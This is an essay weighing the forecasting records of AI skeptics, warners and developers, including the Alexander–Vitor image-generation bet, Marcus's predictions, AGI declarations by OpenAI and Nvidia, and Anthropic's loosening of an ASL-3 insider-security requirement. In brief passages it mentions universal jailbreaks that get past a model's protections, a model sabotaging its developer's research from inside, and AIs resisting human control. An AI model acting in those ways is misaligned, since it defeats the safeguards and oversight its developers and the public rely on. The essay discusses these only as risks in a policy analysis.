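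In the same interview, Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. ChatGPT answered that nobody had specified this. He predicted that such blunders would become rarer as companies improved their systems but would never quite disappear, which is a much safer forecast than the one Alexander attributes to him. He also wrote in 2022 that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, and said in 2023 that he would not have guessed ChatGPT was possible.

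In 2026 Pinker mainly defends a broader claim. In the passage of his letter that Alexander quotes, he argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had said much the same in 2022, so this wasn't a new position he had retreated to. But the claim is hard to score because it has no deadline. He told the Harvard Gazette that machines will "probably always" exceed people in some challenges and not in others.

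On 23 November Pinker turned the criticism on Alexander, complaining in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three without giving a date. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical commentary on the exchange, Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points". He is right that nobody can score an undated probability of extinction.

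Directly after citing the odds of extinction, Pinker notes that *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that the forecast was for everyone to die in 2027. But the opening passage of Pinker's own essay puts the killing in the middle of 2030. Alexander cut the end off Pinker's sentence and Pinker ran together two of Alexander's dates, and each change made the other man's forecast look worse than it was.

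### A bet about a llama

The 2022 argument over what better models would fix also led to a formal wager. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt put it on the fox. Combining the parts of a description correctly is called compositionality. Alexander thought a few months of research would fix most such problems. One of his readers, Vitor, thought the problems showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building a human-level AI.

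The two agreed to test the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 with five requests, which Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, lists in full:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
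- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten pictures for each request. If at least one of the ten was right "in every particular" for three of the five requests, Vitor would owe Alexander $100. Otherwise Alexander would pay. If they disagreed, Gwern Branwen would decide.

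These terms are more precise than almost anything else in the AI debate, yet people argued about them for three years.

| Date of the pictures | Image generator | Requests met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Raters at Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
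| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Branwen agreeing that he had won |

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander wrote that Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen did not generate images of people, so robots took their place. Alexander accepted one as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer" because it wore a little hat, and said he was willing to be lenient.

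His readers were not convinced, so Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI systems, had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Most accepted the cat. They split evenly over the llama because some thought the object on its rear was a globe. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company's staff described themselves as AI optimists who expected the models to succeed soon, but they concluded that the bet was still undecided.

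Alexander retracted his claim, added it to his public list of mistakes and apologised to Vitor, in a post that Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* preserves. The concession was straightforward and somewhat embarrassing for him. His mistake is easy to understand, because he stood to win and gave the pictures the benefit of the doubt wherever the wording was ambiguous.

Other optimists took a miss less well. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 85 forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of yes on the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). The question named Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. When his team tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, the llama still had no bell on its tail and the raven had no key in its mouth. Only two of ten farmer images passed, and the others failed mainly because of the colour of the ball, according to Surge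 AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Alexander describes outrage on prediction markets, where one commenter asked whether Chen was joking and another insulted him. They disputed the resolution, although the criterion had included the words "every particular" from the beginning.

GPT-4o met all five requests in 2025, each on the first attempt. Branwen still had to decide whether the basketball counted as red, and he accepted it because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

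Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the written terms required only three correct pictures out of five. The next day Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won but denied that the result showed mastery. The five requests had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their systems on them. Within a few minutes, Marcus also found scenes that GPT-4o got wrong. He asked for a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

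That scene is much more complicated than anything in the bet, so the failure doesn't show that GPT-4o had merely memorised the old requests. A better check would be a new scene about as difficult as the old ones, and Marcus tried one of those too. He asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and reports that GPT-4o got it right. This is only one picture, but it is evidence against his own suspicion, and he deserves credit for including it.

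Alexander himself published an example of GPT-4o failing on a difficult scene he had devised, with a fox, a newspaper and another raven. So he and Marcus agreed about what the system could and couldn't do. They disagreed about whether to call it "mastery", a word that wasn't in the terms of the bet.

### Marcus's lists and wagers

Marcus has made far more testable forecasts than Pinker has. Aaronson noted in 2022 that Marcus and Alexander had both offered concrete bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030, and was struck that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

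Marcus's examples of AI failure often don't hold up. The trophies are one case. Another appears in the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. Marcus had asked a chatbot for a table of every US state with its population, area and income, and it had left some states out. The post reports that OpenAI's o1, which was already available for $20 a month, listed all fifty states when given the same questions and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found. If Marcus meant his examples to show what AI in general couldn't do, they were out of date when he published them, which is worse than an unlucky forecast.

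Marcus's underlying claim is harder to refute than his examples. Even Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, reports that Marcus agrees each GPT solves more problems than the last. Marcus argued that the models' absurd mistakes show they can't model the world, and that more text won't give them this ability. In June 2022 he wrote that what mattered was whether the same general kind of failure kept recurring, regardless of whether specific examples were fixed. So when a new model handles an old example correctly, he can offer another without moving the goalposts.

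Under this standard, a determined critic can always find a harder example. Marcus partly fixed this problem in 2025 by predicting that counterexamples in image generation "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". He didn't define "easy", but he reported finding half a dozen failures that would be obvious to a teenager in less than an hour of searching. If somebody repeats the search under those conditions in December 2027, the result should be reasonably clear.

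Two of his other public challenges are still open. One is a list of achievements he proposed for AI, and forecasters at Metaculus have put the chance that more than two of them will happen before 2030 at 97 percent. The other is a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about the state of AI at the end of 2027. Its ten tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, which may be harder to judge than the basketball was for Branwen. For example, the judges may have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, given that there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and that a mathematician worked on the proof together with Claude.

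Marcus has also said that AI won't kill everyone by 2030, a forecast that nobody would be alive to score if it were wrong. He will almost certainly be right, but he won't get much credit for it, because most warners also think that people will probably survive until then.

### What the enthusiasts and warners got wrong

When Vitor proposed the bet on images, he reminded Alexander of an earlier forecast. By Vitor's account, Alexander had predicted in 2020 that there would be GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) by about 2022. That would have been several hundred times the size of GPT-3, and no such model appeared. Alexander quoted the reminder in both of his posts claiming victory but didn't reply to it in either. He had been right that models would become much more capable but wrong about how large they would get, and it would have helped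 if he had explained why he thought the capability forecast didn't depend on the size forecast.

Older forecasts by enthusiasts missed by more. The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* describes how the AI laboratory at MIT assigned Gerald Sussman to solve computer vision in a summer in 1966. More than fifty years later, researchers were still working on it. Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was thirty years early. Neither man was warning of anything, but both misses are relevant because people who now extrapolate AI's progress rely on the same kind of judgement about how hard the remaining problems are.

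Warners have also had an impressive success. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks the scenario has held up surprisingly well, and his praise carries some weight because he doubts Kokotajlo's larger claim that superintelligence is imminent.

A scenario is harder to score than a tournament question because it makes many claims at once, usually without probabilities, and a reader who already knows what happened will notice the hits more easily than the misses. In 2021 many people wrote about the future of AI, and Kokotajlo's scenario is famous partly because it turned out well. Singling it out therefore exaggerates how much foresight warners had as a group, just as singling out skeptics' best-known misses makes skeptics look worse than they were.

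Kokotajlo and his colleagues also graded *AI 2027* themselves and published how far it fell short. Few skeptics have published anything comparable about their own forecasts. Such grading is easier for people whose job is forecasting, but a critic of AI could also go through five years of their own essays and mark each prediction right or wrong.

### Slow effects on the economy

Skeptics have a better record on AI's economic effects. Some accepted that the technology would improve but expected businesses to take a long time to benefit. In 2024, for example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add no more than 0.66 percent over ten years to total factor productivity, the part of economic output that more workers and equipment can't explain. Williams puts the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the skeptics who take rapid progress seriously but doubt that it will soon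 lead to superintelligence.

The official figures fit this view so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, which is an ordinary rate for the United States and at the low end of its range over the past two years. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who assumed that clever machines would quickly make whole economies more productive needs to explain why productivity growth has stayed ordinary.

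Acemoglu's estimate concerns a different measure and runs until 2034, so it is much too early to say he was right. The figures are also weak evidence about the more dramatic growth forecasts, which usually depend on AI that can do nearly all human work. The 2022 tournament should help settle part of this argument, because its questions for 2030 include how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force and what share of American output comes from software and information services.

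## Whether both sides are held to the same standard

Skeptics and warners both complain that the other camp gets away with things they never could. Checking such a complaint requires rules that don't mention either camp. Four of them follow from the cases so far:

1. State in advance what would count for or against your claim.
2. When it happens, or fails to happen by the date you gave, admit it.
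3. If you blame an auxiliary assumption, become somewhat less confident in your main claim.
4. Answer for your own words and not for an ally's.

An even standard means that everyone in the debate has to follow the same four rules.

The rule about allies applies to credit as well as blame. Emily Bender doesn't have to defend Gary Marcus's examples of chatbot mistakes, and Daniel Kokotajlo doesn't have to defend Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of extinction. Likewise, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has held up well, but that doesn't make others who share his views better forecasters.

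Two sides can be held to the same standard without having the same burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the defence doesn't have to prove anything, but neither lawyer may hide evidence or coach a witness to lie. Likewise, people who warn about AI risk may have more or less to prove than skeptics, but both have to follow the same rules.

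In 2014, Scott Alexander warned against a common way of breaking an even standard, which he called "isolated demands for rigor." He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who said that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so the cow can't belong to the man who bought it last year. But he still expects his bank to return the money he deposited last week. Doubting that things stay the same is respectable philosophy, but Heraclitus is at fault for dropping the doubt when it would cost him money.

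A skeptic of AI risk makes an isolated demand for rigor if they insist on experimental proof that AI could cause a catastrophe but accept a loose comparison with electricity as proof that it won't. Someone who warns about AI risk does the same if they dismiss a thousand harmless chatbot conversations as uninformative but treat one sinister conversation as decisive.

### Who has more to prove

One argument for demanding stronger evidence from people who warn about AI risk is that events like the ones they predict hardly ever happen. The view Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective" holds that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every mental task, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. This would be the largest and fastest transformation in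 human history, so Williams thinks people should initially consider it unlikely and ask for extraordinary evidence.

Suppose Tom initially gives this view a probability of 1 percent and Ines gives it 20 percent. Both then see evidence that is twenty times as likely if the view is true as if it is false. Tom should now be at about 17 percent and Ines at about 83 percent. They still disagree sharply, but neither has used a double standard, because both gave the evidence the same weight.

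How low the starting probability should be depends on the exact claim. Someone who warns that the chance of catastrophe is at least 5 percent is claiming much less than someone who says 99 percent, and so has less to prove. Someone who puts the chance below one in a thousand is also making a bold claim about a technology that nobody understands well, and should have a good argument for it.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible AI scepticism, but he sets a high standard for it. In his view, responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving fast. They don't deny what it can already do, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. He counts Steven Pinker among them.

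He adds that he knows of no knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective, so such skeptics have to allow that it might be right, and he thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. In his view, the strongest reasons for doubt concern only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually.

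The point about direction matters to governments, since a country that needs rules for extremely capable AI by 2045 rather than 2028 still needs them. But speed matters a great deal to the argument that AI is dangerous. Barnett and colleagues expect people to have time to notice AIs resisting control and correct them, and a slower transition would give people more time. So those who warn about AI could be right about where it is heading and still be wrong that it will end in catastrophe.

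Another argument for an unequal burden of proof is that anyone proposing a measure with downsides should have to justify it. Lifland and colleagues want an urgent pause or slowdown, which could delay new medicines, so it is fair to ask them to defend it. But the same principle applies to AI companies, which are asking everyone else to accept whatever risk their machines create. Governments already make drug companies show that a new medicine is acceptably safe before selling it. Both sides of the AI debate therefore bear the burden of proof, because each wants to impose losses or risks on other people.

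People who warn about AI risk often reply that missing a real catastrophe would be far worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't make the probability larger. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a dam will fail this spring. Moving people and livestock out of the valley would cost $1 million and would avoid $200 million of losses if the dam failed. She should recommend the move, because 2 percent of $200 million is $4 million, which is more than the move would cost. But she should still write "2 percent" in her report. If she writes "40 percent" to get the council's attention, she is misleading the council, and it will have much less reason to trust her next warning if the dam holds. Reporting 2 percent would let her defend her advice after a quiet spring without pretending that the dam had nearly failed.

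High stakes can't justify everything, because anyone could then demand anything by imagining a terrible enough disaster. But a small chance of an enormous loss usually justifies at least the cost of finding out more. After scientists found evidence that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, governments didn't take drastic precautions. They paid astronomers to look for large asteroids, which was cheap, and the astronomers found that the near-term risk was small. Finding out more is harder for AI, because nobody can observe a machine that doesn't exist yet.

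### Doubters who state no view of their own

On the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that scrutiny falls mostly on people who expect AI to cause disaster. According to the participant, these people publish models and arguments and let others attack the premises, while doubters look for flaws and ask for a falsifiable claim but seldom offer anything others could attack. The participant asked readers to imagine the reverse, with optimists laying out a long argument that AI will go well and a scattered group of critics cheering whenever a step failed.

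One person thought it a very bad sign that some warners were more than 99 percent sure of doom but made no unusual predictions about what would happen first. Another participant replied that falsifiability is symmetric. If warners and optimists expect the same events until the catastrophe, no earlier event can refute either of them. Warners had made risky predictions compared with people who thought AGI impossible in their lifetimes, but not compared with people who expected AGI and thought it would be harmless.

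This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who is 99 percent sure. If both sides expect the same events, those events have a likelihood ratio of one and can't have raised anybody's confidence. That confidence must then rest entirely on theoretical arguments, which well-informed people dispute. An optimist who is 99 percent sure that AI will be safe has the same problem.

The complaint is too broad a description of skeptics. Marcus has made a dated forecast about image generators and a bet on ten tasks, and Daron Acemoglu has given a numerical estimate of AI's contribution to productivity. François Chollet builds tests that anyone can use to challenge him. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities for a catastrophe by 2100. Barnett and colleagues expect a gradual transition, which events could also refute.

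The complaint is more accurate about risk skeptics who never say how likely they think a catastrophe is. Many of the skeptics' clearest forecasts are about AI's abilities or economic effects, so they reveal little about the danger. But people who warn of catastrophe can be just as vague. Alexander, for example, gives odds of extinction but no date.

A critic can show that an argument for doom fails without offering a view of their own, just as an auditor can show that a company's accounts don't add up without drawing up better ones. But the critic has then shown only that this argument fails. Someone who goes on to say that companies should keep building more powerful AI is assuming that it is safe enough, and has to defend that assumption like any other claim.

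### When the accusation protects itself

An accusation can also be an immunizing strategy. Suppose an enthusiast believes that everyone who denies a machine's intelligence does so out of wounded pride. The enthusiast can then treat a bad argument as evidence of that pride and a good one as an unusually skilled attempt to hide it, so no denial could count against the belief that the machine is intelligent.

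In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, the blogger joshdmay thinks that intellectuals feel a strong need to condemn AI because it threatens their professional identity and status, and because many technology executives came to support President Trump. On this account, they use whatever arguments are at hand, regardless of quality.

Some people probably do make weak arguments because AI threatens their status. But that theory can't identify which arguments are weak, so someone still has to find the flaw in each one. The theory could also be tested. If status anxiety is the main cause, people whose status AI doesn't threaten should find the same arguments much less convincing.

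Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey is inconsistent about whether to discuss skeptics' motives. In the introduction, they hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of people who doubt AI's dangers. Later they take the better approach and write that they can't in good faith comment on whether any skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive.

One way to test the fairness of someone who alleges goalpost moving is to ask them for a denial of machine intelligence that they consider correct. Primož Krašovec criticises the AI effect but agrees that early AI programs were not intelligent. An accuser who has no such example may be unable to recognise a justified denial.

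Skeptics also explain their opponents away. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, complains that after companies announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026, enthusiasts treated even a simple request for evidence as a lack of faith. He also describes online attacks on critics such as Bender. If enthusiasts did this, he is right to object. But he adds that they are lashing out because they dimly sense that fuel shortages and local resistance to data centres will end the boom, and that corporations are "surely" orchestrating some of the attacks. He asks enthusiasts for evidence, yet he guesses at their motives and gives no evidence that corporations are involved.

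In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to sitting through a church service for someone else's faith. This probably describes well how it feels to be the only doubter in the room, but people can hold a true belief with religious fervour.

Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they can't replace the check. Under an even standard, anyone may bring up motives as long as they do so for both sides.

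### Declaring that AGI has arrived

A critic who moves a goalpost makes it harder for a machine to succeed. Developers have an incentive to make it easier, which they can do by announcing success without applying the criterion they once set.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets this remark beside the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is clear enough that someone could try to measure whether a system meets it, though people could argue about what to include in "most".

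Brockman doesn't seem to have offered such a measurement. According to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's examples of Astra's abilities included laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, which cover far less than most paid work.

Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a news report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman also said that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, though it had been one in an earlier agreement with Microsoft. By September, declaring AGI was mostly a matter of publicity for OpenAI.

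Reporters disagreed on whether OpenAI had made the claim. Franzen wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that it wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Brockman's hedging was more honest than a flat announcement would have been, and he may turn out to be right. But if Marcus had responded to a machine's success by calling intelligence a spiritual concept, enthusiasts would have accused him of moving the goalposts.

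Three days later, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such declaration that year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes. In March he had cited the success of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

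These statements don't strictly contradict one another, since an AGI that arrived in March would still exist in September. But they are easier to explain if Huang has no fixed criterion for AGI. TechSpot suspects he just wants to sell more of the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. TechSpot may be right, but a commercial motive wouldn't prove Huang wrong, just as wounded pride wouldn't prove a critic wrong. The better objection is that he never said what would have to be true for AGI not to have arrived.

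### A change to a security requirement

Anthropic's treatment of one of its own criteria is more serious, because the criterion was part of a safety policy. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it has adequate safeguards. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's protections.

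On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed who counted as an attacker under this standard. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which presumably meant skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer could qualify.

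Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the new wording as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

The company gave its reasons in a changelog attached to the policy. ASL-3 is meant for two kinds of danger:

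- **Weapons.** A model might help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It thinks they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's protections, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights.
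- **Automated research.** A model might be able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that such a model would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't generally require anyone to steal it.

These are real arguments about the danger, and outsiders can examine them. The one about weapons has a gap. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm, because a single employee could put a stolen copy online, where large numbers of people could use it.

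Anthropic deserves some credit for applying ASL-3 when it did. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic calls this a precaution, because it hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed the protections but couldn't rule it out. But its policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when it can't show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic therefore had to meet the standard or use equally reassuring temporary measures, so the exact wording mattered.

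Anthropic loosened the requirement shortly before announcing that it had met it. This isn't goalpost moving in the strict sense, which means making a requirement harder after it has been met. Anthropic may be right that the stricter requirement was unnecessary, but readers will still want to know whether the company could have met it, and Anthropic didn't say in the changelog.

Anthropic did publish the old wording alongside its reasons for the change, which let outsiders notice it. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. In October 2024 it had already admitted several occasions when it hadn't fully followed its policy, including a round of tests it finished three days late.

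Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Announcing such an exception beforehand is much better than finding one afterwards. Anthropic didn't rely on this exception in May 2025.

Critics doubt that voluntary promises can last. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports a safety researcher's view that such promises work only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure outweighs them. Anthropic has since rewritten its whole safety policy, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

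A threshold that Anthropic clarified in April 2026 may be a fairer test of the company. It concerns AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and Anthropic explained that this means progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before used a different baseline, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold for outsiders to watch whether the company keeps to its April wording.

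### Three records compared

Marcus, Kokotajlo and Anthropic have all published enough for others to apply the four rules to them. That makes them unusual, so the comparison can't show whether skeptics, warners or developers are more honest in general.

| Rule | Marcus, a skeptic | Kokotajlo, a warner | Anthropic, a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the criterion in advance | Mostly. He has made a dated forecast and a bet on ten tasks, but didn't define "easy" in the forecast. | Yes for when AGI will arrive. His dates don't test whether it will be dangerous. | Yes, in a public policy, but it loosened a requirement eight days before announcing that the standard was in force. |
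| Concede when it is met or missed | Partly. He granted that Alexander had won the image bet, but some of his examples of AI's failures were already out of date. | Yes. He graded *AI 2027* and published how far events had fallen behind it. | Partly. It listed its own lapses in 2024, but didn't say in the 2025 changelog whether it could have met the old requirement. |
| Lose confidence when blaming an auxiliary assumption | Unclear. He suspected that companies had trained on the bet's requests and reported a result that went against this, but gave no probabilities. | Yes for his dates, which he moved in both directions. The delays didn't test his belief in the danger. | Doesn't apply, since it wasn't explaining a failed prediction. |
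| Answer for one's own words | Disputed. Forrester accuses him of using two standards for AGI, and he would need to explain how they fit together. | Yes. His group publishes a list of his past forecasts. | Yes. It published the old wording and its reasons for the change. |
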